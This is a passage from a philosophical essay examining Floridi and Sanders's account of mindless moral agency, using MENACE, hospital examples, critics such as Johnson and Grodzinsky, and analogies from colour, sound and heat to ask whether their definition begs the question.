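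### MENACE, the matchbox machine

The adaptability criterion distinguishes changing state from changing the rules for changing state. Floridi explains this with MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and coloured beads. Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, recommends Michie's method to readers who want to experiment with a learning machine without buying a computer.

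MENACE always makes the first move. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) counts 287 different positions in which it might have to play, treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same position. Each position has its own matchbox, and each colour of bead stands for a move to a particular square. To find out what MENACE will play, its operator takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forwards. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front gives the move.

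After the game, the operator adjusts the three or four boxes that MENACE used. If MENACE lost, he removes from each box the bead that gave the move. If it drew, he returns that bead and adds one more of the same colour. If it won, he returns the bead and adds three more.

The box for the empty board, for example, starts with four beads for a corner, four for the middle of a side and four for the centre. The chance that MENACE opens in the centre is therefore 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. If it does and loses, only 3 of the remaining 11 beads are for the centre, so the chance falls to 27 per cent. After a draw, the chance rises to 5 in 13, or 38 per cent, and after a win to 7 in 15, or 47 per cent. Boxes for later positions start with fewer beads of each colour, because Michie thought that later moves were more likely to be responsible for the result. In the last boxes, which have only one bead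 of each colour, a single loss rules out a move permanently.

Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what we can observe. Suppose we watch one game and see only the board. MENACE is interactive, because it and its opponent respond to each other's moves. Floridi also counts it as autonomous, because what we can see does not determine its next move. But we cannot tell from one game whether its way of choosing moves ever changes, so at this level it is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

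If we watch a whole tournament, we might find statistically that MENACE opened in the centre a third of the time in early games and about half the time in later ones. At this level, the games it has played have changed its rule for choosing an opening. It is therefore adaptive, and since it is still interactive and autonomous, it is an agent.

Now suppose that we can also look inside the boxes and read the operator's instructions. We would see that the chance of opening in the centre is the number of centre beads divided by the total number in the box. This rule has stayed the same throughout the tournament. Only the numbers of beads have changed, and they are part of MENACE's state, like the position on the board. Floridi concludes that MENACE is still interactive and autonomous at this level, but not adaptive, so it is not an agent.

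Floridi also says that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if we can see an agent's transition rules stored in its internal state. This does not obviously fit his verdict on the open boxes, since the beads are visible and determine how likely each move is.

Adaptability does not require an agent to become good at its task. Floridi says that MENACE cannot lose after enough games, but when Michie simulated the machine on a computer, the simulated player did not become infallible in two runs against an opponent that moved at random. He thought the rewards and penalties were almost certainly too strong, so that the player settled on bad moves too early. An observer of those games could still have seen its play change with experience.

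Most users of commercial software are like the spectators at the tournament. Someone with a mail filter that learns their preferences can see which messages it blocks and how this changes over time, but cannot read the code. The filter is an agent at this user's level, but not at the level of a programmer who reads the code and finds a fixed procedure that updates stored numbers. Floridi thinks the level that hides the code is the appropriate one for software whose users have no access to the code.

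### From agents to moral agents

Floridi calls an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and he counts an agent as a moral agent if and only if it can perform such actions. The agent need not have a reason for what it does, so he is not using "action" in Davidson's sense.

The criterion does not specify how to judge a moral agent's conduct. Floridi says it is neither consequentialist nor intentionalist, since it does not commit us to judging agents by the outcomes of their actions or by their intentions. Someone who thinks intentions matter in evaluating conduct could still accept the criterion as a way to decide whose conduct to evaluate.

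Floridi and Sanders apply their definition to a hypothetical case in a hospital. We watch through a security camera and can also tell how interactive, autonomous and adaptable everything in view is. Two of the things we observe, H and W, record information about a patient's health, adjust the room's temperature without waiting for a stimulus, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have succeeded. They are therefore both agents. H then kills a patient, and W cures one. Each responded to new information and could have acted differently, and neither was simply following fixed instructions. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. They then reveal that one is human and the other is artificial, and ask whether the reader can tell the difference.

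Floridi does not say which is which, and readers cannot tell from the description. Those who think only the human is a moral agent have to name something missing from the description. Floridi expects them to suggest goals, intentions, freedom or responsibility, and he replies to each.

Both nurses in the morphine case are moral agents by this criterion, and each caused an evil. Floridi calls an agent accountable for an evil if it is the source of that evil. He would distinguish the murderer from the nurse who made a mistake only later, when asking whether an accountable agent is also to blame.

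### The threshold between good and bad

Floridi uses what he calls a threshold function to determine whether a moral agent is good or bad. At a given level of abstraction, the function takes the values of all the observables and returns another value. People agree in advance on a limit for this value, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if it never lets the value exceed the tolerance. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders write that an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

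Suppose a mail filter sorts 1,000 messages, letting through 9 that it should have blocked and blocking 3 that it should have let through. If the threshold function is the percentage of messages the filter gets wrong, its value is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2 per cent. The filter is morally good if the tolerance is 2 per cent and morally bad if the tolerance is 1 per cent. Floridi says that human beings have to choose the tolerance using ethical judgement. We could not work out which tolerance to use by studying the filter more closely.

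They also have to choose the function. In the simple percentage, blocking a job offer counts the same as letting through an advertisement. If the filter's users thought blocking a genuine message was ten times as bad, they could count each of those mistakes ten times. The value would then be (9 + 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3.9 per cent, and the filter would be bad at either tolerance.

A machine that learns can fail the requirement that the value never exceeds the tolerance because of its early mistakes. A filter that makes its first mistake on the twentieth message has an error rate of 5 per cent at that point, even if it makes hardly any mistakes afterwards. Its users might therefore start counting only after a trial period. Floridi and Sanders had earlier judged a filter bad if it got any message wrong, but Floridi thinks a fixed percentage is more realistic for a filter that keeps adapting.

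Floridi makes a similar allowance for MENACE. A company might sell a computer game in which customers play against something like MENACE, and the game may fail in the market if they can beat it too easily. Floridi treats this as a moral matter, with what he admits is "a little contrivance". His threshold function gives the number of games that the machine needs to play before it never loses again, and the machine is unethical if this number is above an agreed limit.

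One example is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and can adjust its own operating criteria. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, both expressed as lists of numbers. The thermostat is good if it keeps this distance within the tolerance.

Floridi is less sure that such calculations could apply to human beings. Followers of Hobbes think science will eventually describe a person as a transition system with known states and rules, while their opponents think this is impossible in principle. Floridi himself thinks thresholds for moral agents are probably only partly quantifiable, and that people usually settle them by some form of consensus. He gives the example of companies, which people expect to offer equal opportunities, good working conditions and honest service, although nobody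 has yet quantified these expectations.

### Why they wanted such a concept

Floridi thinks ethicists have thought too little about what can be a moral agent. Since the 1960s, environmental philosophers have argued for a much wider class of moral patients, but few people have reconsidered the class of moral agents. The main exception he mentions is business ethics, which has extended the class to companies, partnerships and governments. Even there, he says, people count an organisation as an agent only because they can reduce it to a group of human beings.

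The criteria apply directly to organisations. A company interacts with its employees and other companies, makes changes that originate inside it, and adapts how it makes decisions. We can therefore treat it as an agent without deciding whether it has a mind or tracing everything it does to particular people. Floridi thinks this helps with what he calls distributed morality, in which large-scale good or harm results from local interactions among many agents. In later work on that subject, he attributes the renewed interest in widening the concept of a moral agent to the spread of artificial agents and of systems that combine different kinds of agent.

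The criteria also allow animals to be moral agents. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, may be playing a game when it finds someone under the rubble, but it helps save a life.

Floridi and Sanders were most concerned with software. In *Artificial Evil*, they start from a traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, which human beings produce, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine, which they do not. They argue that autonomous programs have revealed a new class of hybrid cases. In a 2001 text that Stahl quotes, they already call artificial agents "legitimate sources of im/moral actions" and conclude that the class of moral agents should include them.

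Floridi accepts that it is often right to hold programmers to account for what their programs do, but he does not think investigators can always find anyone to hold to account. Suppose a pump that has learned to adjust its doses gives a patient too much morphine. One team wrote the specification and another wrote the code. Managers decided how much testing to do, the company bought some components from a supplier that cannot say who made them, and a contractor has since updated the software. The pump has also changed its own rules in response to hundreds of patients, in ways none of these people foresaw. Floridi thinks we can identify the pump as a source of the evil even if no individual or group of people was one.

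He also thinks we could apply professional standards to such agents. In 1992 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics with sixteen guidelines. Floridi finds that fifteen of them make sense for artificial agents. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding, and he is not sure it is reasonable to expect that of human software engineers either.

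## Does the technical definition beg the question?

An argument begs the question when it uses as a premise the claim in dispute, or one that only people who accept that claim would grant. If you argue that your brother is honest because he told you so, you beg the question, even if he is honest. A definition is not an argument, so Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent cannot beg the question unless someone uses it in an argument. They use it to argue that some machines are moral agents whether or not they have minds. Their main example is H and W, the human and the machine that treat patients in a hospital.

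A critic could set out the charge like this:

1. People disagree about whether a being needs mental states to be a moral agent.
2. Floridi and Sanders describe H and W at a level of abstraction that includes no mental states.
3. At that level, a being with mental states and a being without them can fit the same description.
4. Readers would therefore be unable to tell H from W whether or not moral agency requires mental states.
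5. So the fact that readers cannot tell them apart is no evidence that moral agency does without mental states.

Floridi and Sanders could complete their argument by adding the premise that their level of abstraction includes everything relevant to moral agency. But that premise contradicts the standard account, so nobody who holds that account would grant it.

Suppose a pharmacist compares a morphine tablet with a sugar tablet by weight and diameter alone and finds no difference. This shows that she needs to measure other properties, not that morphine is irrelevant to pain relief.

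Floridi compares his method to Turing's test, but a machine can fail that test. The judge chooses the questions and may detect a machine that cannot follow a joke. Readers of the hospital case cannot question H or W, and Floridi and Sanders stipulate that both fit the description, so no reader could reach a different result.

A match at one level of abstraction proves little, as Floridi's own example of earthquakes shows. A person and an earthquake match at his most abstract level, and he concludes that the level leaves out too much, not that earthquakes are agents. A critic could argue that the level at which H and W match also leaves out too much.

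Floridi could answer that both sides agree about earthquakes, so he can use that verdict as a premise, whereas the critic's verdict on machines is in dispute. This is fair, but it doesn't give him a reason to stop at interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. He says he is following recent literature, and that the right level probably includes these three criteria, which leaves room for others. He also requires that human beings count as moral agents at the right level, but they would also count at a level that included beliefs and intentions.

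His wider philosophy might supply the missing reason. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) traces his account of moral agency to his view that everything that exists, including people, stones and databases, is an informational entity and therefore has some worth. Someone who believes this may well expect to be able to describe everything that matters about a moral agent in terms of data and states. But few defenders of the standard account share the belief, so it can't be what persuades them.

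An engineer who wants to build an artificial moral agent can run into the same problem by insisting from the start that moral agency be defined in terms a computer can implement. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to work on. But as a premise about what moral agency is, it assumes that such terms can capture everything essential to moral agency, which the critics deny.

### "Actions", "decisions" and "choices"

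The description of H and W also uses language that suggests minds. Floridi writes that both take "flexible decisions", that neither is simply following orders, and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. His criterion for a moral agent requires it to be capable of a certain kind of "action".

On the standard account, these words already imply a mind. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri hold that the systems Floridi has in mind only behave and do not act. Their example is a program that screens job applicants or helps doctors diagnose patients. Its outputs may matter a great deal morally, they say, but this does not show that it understands justice, responsibility or harm. It processes information and reacts according to its algorithms. They conclude that Floridi's criteria blur the distinction between moral action and behaviour that merely has moral consequences.

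Floridi could be using "decision" and "choice" in their ordinary sense or in a technical one. If he means the ordinary sense, he is telling readers that the machine decides and chooses as people do. Many will agree that it is a moral agent, but only because they are picturing something with a mind. If he means a technical sense, "W decided to lower the temperature" means only that W passed from one state to another when its rules also allowed a different one. A fruit machine does the same each time somebody pulls the lever. Floridi would not call the fruit machine an agent, because it is not adaptive, but the comparison shows how much of the story's appeal comes from the ordinary meanings of these words.

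Floridi and Sanders could remove those words from the definition fairly easily. They could say that a transition is morally qualifiable if it can cause good or evil, and that an agent is a moral agent if it can make such transitions. An infusion pump that revises its own dosing rules would still qualify. But without the word "action", they would find it harder to persuade readers that they have defined moral agency.

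In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) write "learning*" and "intentionality*" when they discuss a machine that might meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions. They use the asterisks to remind the reader not to assume that a machine's learning or intentionality is the same as a person's.

### Levels that leave out people

Johnson objects to the chosen level for a different reason. She agrees with Floridi and Sanders that we need to pay attention to how we describe a computer's activities. They allow that any level may be useful for some purpose, but she argues that some are "not relevant" to the debate about moral agency, namely those that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it and from the social practices it belongs to.

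Johnson thinks people have it backwards when they treat a machine as a solid object and the social arrangements around it as something vague. She argues that to pick out a computer as a single thing, we have to separate it in thought from the activities that produced it and that give it its function. If we then ask whether it is a moral agent, we have already left out what explains its behaviour.

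Johnson gives the example of a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle. Nobody is operating the mine, and neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under a child's weight. She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. It learns which techniques work on which machines, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. To a user who cannot see the code, this program would probably meet all three of Floridi's criteria. Johnson thinks there is no relevant difference between the program and the landmine, because the program learns as somebody programmed it to and acts together with its designer and user, who took a risk by releasing something they did not understand.

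The program's dependence on its designer and user is a good reason not to forget them, but a weaker reason to deny that the program is an agent. A nurse who gives an injection also depends on a manufacturer, a prescribing doctor and the people who trained her. A full description of the injection would mention them all, but she is still an agent. Johnson would reply that people designed the program for a purpose, while nobody designed the nurse. But if scientists had chosen every gene in the nurse's embryo because they wanted a good nurse, most people would still hold that she could do right and wrong as an adult.

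The question that critics put to Floridi also applies to Johnson's choice of level. A description that must always include the designer and the user will always show that the machine did not act alone. That conclusion follows from the choice of description, just as the match between H and W does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson also worries that calling computers independent moral agents draws attention away from the forces that shape technology. That may be a reason to avoid the phrase, but it doesn't affect whether any computer is an independent moral agent.

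Johnson returned to the subject with Keith Miller, and they credit Floridi and Sanders's paper with drawing attention to the moral status of computer systems that perform tasks for humans.

### Models and instances

Another of Johnson's objections comes closer to the charge of begging the question. She argues that a model of moral thought need not be an instance of it. She accepts that cognitive scientists' computer models of thought have changed many concepts. But calling computers moral agents means claiming that a new kind of moral being exists, and the success of a model does not establish that. She thinks the mistake is understandable because computers not only represent things but also behave, sometimes with serious effects on moral patients.

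Some models are instances of what they model and others are not. A computer simulation of a storm is not a storm, because a storm requires wind and water as well as a pattern of changes. But a computer simulation of somebody adding 7 and 5 does add them, because adding only requires getting from the inputs to the right output by a suitable procedure. To apply Johnson's distinction to moral agency, we would have to know whether moral agency is more like adding or more like a storm. Floridi would say that it is like adding, at least at his level of abstraction, and Johnson would say that it is not. The distinction therefore clarifies what they have to argue about, but it does not settle the argument in Johnson's favor.

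It also applies less well to Floridi than to a cognitive scientist. By "model" Floridi means only a description, and he claims that H and W have the same one, not that W contains a model of moral thought. If so, H and W share every feature in the description, but they may still differ in features it omits, and moral agency may depend on those differences.

### The designer's view

Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the method of levels but use it to argue against the conclusion. They compare a user's view of an artificial agent with its designer's view, and they consider agents that work from tables. An infusion pump, for example, might have a table that gives a dose for every combination of pain score and breathing rate. They distinguish tables the agent cannot modify from those it can modify and those it can modify fully.

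An agent with an unmodifiable table might seem much like a human being to its user, but the designer, who can see the table, sees a clear difference. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They also argue that even if an agent could fully modify its table and met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer would keep strong moral responsibility.

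Floridi could accept much of this. At the designer's level, where the fixed table is visible, the pump would not be adaptive because the table does not change with experience. Floridi would agree that the pump is not an agent at that level. He could also agree that a designer is responsible for a fully modifiable agent, since he thinks that something can be a source of evil while somebody else is to blame for it. The remaining disagreement is about which level should decide whether a machine is a moral agent.

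Floridi's position has an awkward consequence. In his view, the appropriate level of abstraction for a piece of software depends on whether its users can read the code. Suppose a company publishes the code of its mail filter on a Tuesday. Users who read it can see a fixed procedure updating stored numbers, and at their new level the filter is no longer an agent, even though it sorts mail exactly as it did on Monday. If on both days it blocks a message that would have saved someone's life, it is hard to believe that a moral agent caused the harm on Monday but not on Tuesday.

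The designer's view is also a problem for the critics, because it could exclude people. If neuroscientists found the rule by which a person's brain changes with experience, and that rule stayed the same throughout life, a nurse who learns from her mistakes would look like the mail filter at that level, with a fixed procedure updating a stored state. Few people would conclude that she had never been a moral agent. So the difference between a human being and a machine at the designer's level may reflect how much of each we can currently read. Critics who want to exclude machines on this basis must explain what is special about a table, beyond the fact that we can see it.

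Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that no levels of abstraction are natural, whereas Floridi writes that there are "natural" levels at which programs that learn are agents. Lucas also criticises how Floridi and Sanders use their three criteria, finds their examples particularly problematic, and draws up a table of how the criteria relate to one another. In his view, the level at which they compare H and W is "too artificial and too simple" to characterise morality naturally.

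Floridi's three criteria are not independent of one another. Adaptability, as he defines it, depends on interaction, so a thing that never interacts with anything cannot be adaptive. He admits that he finds it hard to imagine something that meets only the adaptability criterion.

If Lucas is right that no level is natural, Floridi cannot defend his choice by saying that users naturally see software that way. But then a defender of the standard account cannot say that beliefs and intentions belong to the natural level for describing agents. Each side would need another reason for its choice.

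### Floridi's replies

Floridi anticipates the complaint that his level of abstraction leaves out intentions. He argues that requiring a moral agent to mean or want to do what it does assumes that somebody has privileged access to its mental states, either from a God's-eye view or through an inner intuition. Such access may be possible in theory but is hard to guarantee in practice, so he prefers an analysis that relies only on what people can observe.

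This argument confuses what moral agency requires with how we find out whether something has it. Whether a painting is a forgery depends partly on whether somebody meant to deceive buyers. If the painter died four centuries ago and left no letters, we may never find out what he intended, but we don't conclude that forgery has nothing to do with intent to deceive.

People also don't need privileged access to judge what others intend. If the murderous nurse had looked up the lethal dose of morphine and then falsified the patient's chart, a jury would infer that she meant to kill. This evidence is observable, so Floridi could add it to his level of abstraction. He similarly says that we could require goal-directed behaviour, and that both H and W would meet the requirement. But if W also showed all the evidence of intention that convinces a jury, a defender of the standard account would have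 grounds for saying that W has intentions. W might then be a moral agent, but it would not be an example of mindless morality.

The argument about access works better against critics such as Johnson, who are sure that machines have no mental states. If we know about other people's minds mainly through what they say and do, these critics have to explain why they would deny mental states to a machine that said and did the same things.

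Floridi also appeals to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. He says a consequentialist would still regard human beings as moral agents even at a level that showed them as "mere zombies" without goals, feelings, knowledge or intentions, because they increase or reduce welfare. This is a better kind of argument, since many people accept consequentialism for reasons unrelated to machines.

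Consequentialism may not support Floridi's conclusion, however. A consequentialist says that results determine whether an act is right. This does not imply that everything with results does right or wrong. If it did, earthquakes would do right or wrong too, and Floridi himself excludes them. Johnson points out that utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, urge people to use a principle in choosing how to act and favour rewards and punishments that affect those choices. They assume that the people they address can choose. A utilitarian could consistently say that only beings with minds act, and that results alone determine which of their acts are right.

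Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" and argues that they are not moral agents because they cannot feel, even though they may act like moral agents. The zombie example makes the disagreement vivid, but people's reactions to it seem to depend on the view they already held.

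Floridi answers the objection that machines are not free by saying that they are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, which he considers enough for his purposes. He wants to avoid the debate about determinism, which he thinks is endless because the participants do not state their level of abstraction. But by his own account, a system usually looks non-deterministic because the chosen level leaves out something that determines its next state. Suppose a hidden program sets the time of each dose a pump gives. A nurse cannot predict the next dose from what she sees, but an engineer with access to the program can. The pump is non-deterministic at the nurse's level of abstraction only because that level leaves out the program, and this does not make the pump free.

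Floridi adds that H and W could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. For the matchbox machine MENACE, "it could have chosen differently" means that a different bead could have rolled to the front of the box. The fact that the machine can also learn will not persuade someone who doubts that this counts as choosing.

The reply is somewhat persuasive against Johnson, who holds that morality depends on indeterminism. It is much less persuasive against compatibilists, who would not count a machine as free just because nobody could predict its behavior.

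His most relevant answer to the charge of circularity is that some levels are better than others, for example because they explain more. If his level were better by standards that both sides accept, he would have a reason for choosing it that did not depend on his conclusion.

But the ranking depends on what we want to explain. A description in terms of states and rules will probably explain why a hospital's mail filter blocked an urgent message. To explain why one nurse goes to prison and another goes home after giving the same overdose, we need a level that includes what each of them knew and intended. Floridi says he leaves goals out because a simpler level helps people understand the conduct of groups and institutions. That may be true, but it supports only the claim that his concept is useful for certain tasks. To show that moral agency itself does not require a mind, he would need to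 argue that the concept of moral agency is meant for those tasks rather than for distinguishing murders from accidents.

### Does the standard account beg the question too?

Floridi makes a counter-charge against an imagined opponent who says that animals may seem to behave morally but lack what makes human beings alone responsible, "end of story". He calls this answer "worryingly dogmatic".

Some statements of the standard account do beg the question. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri say that the account assumes a necessary connection between agency and mentality, and that attributing agency to something without mental states is only a metaphor. They think this makes the account more coherent than Floridi's. Perhaps it does, but Floridi denies that the connection is necessary, so they cannot use it as a premise against him. Their claim that machines merely behave also begs the question if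 "merely behave" means "behave without mental states".

Johnson says explicitly that she aims to use the traditional conception of moral agency, and that her opponents can either attack it and offer an alternative or show that computers satisfy it. Floridi and Sanders take the first option. She cannot answer them just by showing that computers fail to satisfy the traditional conception, which they have already rejected.

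Her wording of the test adds to the difficulty. She introduces her five conditions as what action theory requires "for human behavior to be considered action". Philosophers arrived at them by asking what distinguishes a person's drinking from a person's blinking. The claim that anything that acts, human or not, must meet the same conditions is a further step. Philosophers might have listed "moves its body" because every agent they considered had arms and legs, but that would not prove that an agent without limbs is impossible.

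Johnson admits part of this. She writes that the distinction between internal states and outward behaviour comes from the tradition that separates mind and body, and that using it "may well beg the question" whether something non-human can be a moral agent. But her admission is limited, because she thinks computers are excluded by the requirement that the internal states be mental, not by the requirement that they be internal.

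Still, the standard account is less badly placed, because it fits how people ordinarily talk about action and wrongdoing, and the law's distinctions between levels of fault support it further. Someone who proposes to drop a condition that people have long relied on needs a reason. But a modest reason could be enough if it turned out that people relied on the condition only because there were no non-human candidates for moral agency.

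### What would a non-circular argument look like?

A non-circular argument has to start from something a person could accept before deciding whether machines without minds can be moral agents. Floridi and Sanders's examples of search-and-rescue dogs and Oedipus, who killed his father without recognizing him, don't provide that starting point, because neither is an example of moral agency without a mind. The dogs and Oedipus may be moral agents who are not responsible for what they did, but Oedipus had beliefs and intentions, and a rescue dog at least wants and notices things.

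Floridi and Sanders would do better to change the case of H and W. They could tell readers at the start that W is a machine with no beliefs, wants or intentions, and that "deciding" means passing to one of several states that its rules allow. W then cures a patient. If people with no stake in the dispute still said that W had acted rightly, and not just that the cure was a good thing, that would be evidence that the ordinary concept of moral agency does not require a mind. Their agreement would be evidence because they could have refused to say this.

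Companies are closer to the kind of example Floridi and Sanders need. People say that a company did wrong by selling a drug it should have withdrawn, and they rarely ask whether the company has a mind. But a critic can attribute the wrongdoing to the people in the company, who do have minds. Floridi and Sanders would have to find a case in which the company did wrong but none of those people did, and show that this judgment did not depend on treating the company as if it had beliefs and intentions.

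Defenders of the standard account need cases that differ only in someone's mental states, where undecided people judge that only one involves a wrong. Cases where a mental state merely excuses an act are not enough, because an excused act may still be wrong. Lying is a better example. If a nurse tells a patient that a tablet is harmless when she knows it is not, she wrongs him. If she believes it is harmless because the manufacturer misled her, despite her careful checks, many people would say that she does not wrong him. This gives defenders one kind of wrong that depends on a mental state, but leaves open whether killing works in the same way.

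Himma offers a more general argument in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. He holds that a moral agent must be accountable (in Floridi's terms, responsible), and that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. Neither premise simply repeats the conclusion, so an undecided reader can consider them separately. Floridi would reject the first premise, but he would have to give a reason.

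Another possible argument concerns what it takes for a moral requirement to apply to someone. The nurse can treat "do not kill" as a reason to put the syringe down. If only beings that can take a requirement as a reason are bound by it, and if taking something as a reason involves a mental state, then a thing without a mind has no duties to break. Floridi would probably reject the claim that only such beings are bound, since he thinks almost all of a professional code for computing makes sense for artificial agents. An engineer can write "do no harm" into a thermostat's specification and test whether the thermostat complies. A defender of the standard account would have to show that complying with a rule in this way is different from being bound by it, and that moral wrongdoing requires being bound.

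## Is it like redescribing colour as sound?

Even if nobody uses the technical definition in a circular argument, critics can complain that it changes the subject. They can compare it to giving every colour its own sound, with a low note for red, a higher one for green and so on. The pairings might be exact and complete, but a person who knew only the sounds would not have learned what colour is. Likewise, someone who describes moral agents as systems that pass between states may describe those systems perfectly without saying what a moral agent is.

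John Locke tells a similar story in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). A studious blind man, who had consulted his friends and books about colours, announced that he understood what "scarlet" meant. A friend asked what scarlet was, and he replied that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought that we can define "rainbow" for someone who has never seen one, as long as they have seen the colours, by describing its shape, its position and the order of its bands. But we can't define "scarlet" this way, because the idea of scarlet has no simpler parts to list. People can get it only by seeing something scarlet.

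The story therefore counts against a definition of moral agency only if moral agency is more like scarlet than like a rainbow, and it seems more like a rainbow. Parents teach children about right and wrong by talking about doing things on purpose, having accidents and saying sorry, and the standard account is a list of conditions. One of those conditions might still be like scarlet. Some philosophers think that a moral agent must be able to feel shame, and a being that had never felt shame might be in the blind man's position when people described it. But this difficulty with describing shame would matter here only if moral agency requires shame.

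### Colours forty octaves down

Locke's story doesn't show exactly what is wrong with the blind man's answer, but a more precise way of turning colours into sounds makes the problem clearer.

Visible light has frequencies from about 430 terahertz (trillion cycles per second) at the red end to about 750 terahertz at the violet end. Halving a note's frequency lowers it by an octave. Halving the frequencies of light forty times divides them by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and gives a range of about 391 to 682 hertz. This is roughly from the G above middle C to a note between the next E and F.

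For light of a single frequency, this mapping loses nothing, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the light's frequency from the note. Neighbouring colours in the spectrum become neighbouring notes, and the ratios between frequencies stay the same. Green light with a wavelength of 530 nanometres has about 1.23 times the frequency of red light at 650 nanometres, and the corresponding notes, at about 514 and 419 hertz, have the same ratio.

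The mapping fails when you mix colours. If you shine the red and green lights on the same spot in the right proportions, the spot looks very much like pure yellow light at 580 nanometres. The note for that yellow is about 470 hertz. But if you play the notes for red and green together, you hear a chord rather than the note for yellow.

This happens because eyes and ears work differently. Most people have three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible. Two different mixtures of light look the same if they stimulate all three kinds to the same extent. In the inner ear, different frequencies stimulate different places along a membrane, so people can hear two notes at once.

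The mapping is exact, but it leaves out facts that anyone who mixes stage lights needs to know. Someone who had studied only the notes would not know that red and green light can make yellow. They also would not find a single note for magenta, because no single frequency of light looks magenta.

A different mapping could include these facts. Suppose a device plays three notes, one for each kind of cone in the eye, and the loudness of each note depends on how strongly the light reaching the device would stimulate that kind of cone. Lights that look the same would then sound the same. A blind person with this device could learn which lights match and sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, but Locke would say she still did not know what scarlet looks like.

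A description of colour can leave out relations between colours, which a better description could include, or what colours look like, which perhaps no description could convey. Critics who say that no technical description could ever capture moral agency need an objection something like the second, but the example of the red and green lights supports only the first.

### Category mistakes

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle named a related kind of error the "category mistake". In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. He expects another building, but the university is the way everything he has seen is organised.

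Tollon reports in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that in 2014 Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman called it a category mistake to treat human beings and artefacts as interchangeable parts of moral action. Their example is a traffic light and a police officer directing traffic. Both signal to drivers when to stop and go, so they perform the same function, but they are not morally the same.

If a traffic officer holds up an ambulance because she is chatting to a friend, the driver can ask her to explain herself and her superiors can discipline her, whereas if a traffic light holds one up, somebody calls an engineer. This difference shows only that the light can't replace the officer in every respect. Two things can belong to the same category without being interchangeable, as bicycles and lorries are both vehicles. To show that "the traffic light did wrong" is a category mistake, Johnson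 and Noorman would have to show that it makes no sense, not just that it is false.

Ryle's example can also support the other side. The visitor was wrong to think that the university must be something beyond the colleges and the way they work together. Floridi and Sanders could say that their critics make the same mistake when they see that a system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and can cause good or evil, but still ask where the moral agency is. The critics would answer that, unlike the visitor, they are looking for something specific, such as an intention. The dispute is partly about whether moral agency is the organisation of a system or a further feature of it, so calling one view a category mistake does not settle it.

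Ryle's work is also hard to use in defence of the standard account. He introduced the term to attack the idea that a mind is a hidden inner thing that causes outward behaviour. In his view, when we call someone vain or clever, we are mostly talking about what they do and would do in other circumstances. Johnson describes the standard account in terms of internal mental states that cause outward movements, which is close to the idea Ryle rejected.

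### Heat, sound and colour

Some descriptions that seem to cross categories have been very successful. Physicists describe heat in terms of the motion of molecules, for example. In a simple gas, the average energy of motion of a molecule is proportional to the temperature:

½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*kT*

Here *m* is the mass of a molecule, ⟨*v*²⟩ is its average squared speed, *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero. Someone who knew heat only by touch might have objected that describing heat as motion is like describing red as the sound of a trumpet.

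But this description keeps the relations that people already associated with heat. Hot tea warms a cold cup because the tea's faster molecules pass energy to the cup's slower ones. A sealed can may burst in a fire because the gas molecules inside hit its walls harder and more often. The description also corrects some of our judgements and explains why we made them. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, although they are at the same temperature. The railing feels colder because metal carries energy away from the hand more quickly.

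Locke himself favoured a description of this kind. He noticed that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, and suggested that we could understand this if warmth were a motion of tiny particles. He did not think this description conveyed what warmth feels like, so he could tell the story of the trumpet and still accept a mechanical account of what makes things feel hot.

Sound is another example. Physicists describe it as pressure waves in air or another medium. Faster vibrations correspond to higher notes, and larger changes in pressure to louder ones. The description also explains why a bell becomes quieter when somebody pumps the air out of the jar around it. A person deaf from birth can understand all of this.

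Physicists also extended the word "sound" to ultrasound, vibrations above about 20,000 hertz that human beings can't hear. Ultrasound has much in common with the sounds we hear, since it echoes, needs a medium to travel through and is audible to bats. Extending a word in this way can make things clearer, although Johnson claims that using "mental" in an extended sense for computers blurs the idea of moral agency. If machines without minds had as much in common with human moral agents as ultrasound has with audible sound, there would be a good case for extending "moral agent" to them.

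Colour has a successful technical description, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted in 1931. It relied on experiments in which W. D. Wright and John Guild tested seventeen people in total. Each person looked at a small disc divided in two. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the person adjusted a mixture of red, green and blue light in the other half until the halves looked the same. Sometimes no mixture matched, so the person added one of the three lights to the single-wavelength half, and the experimenters recorded that amount as a negative number.

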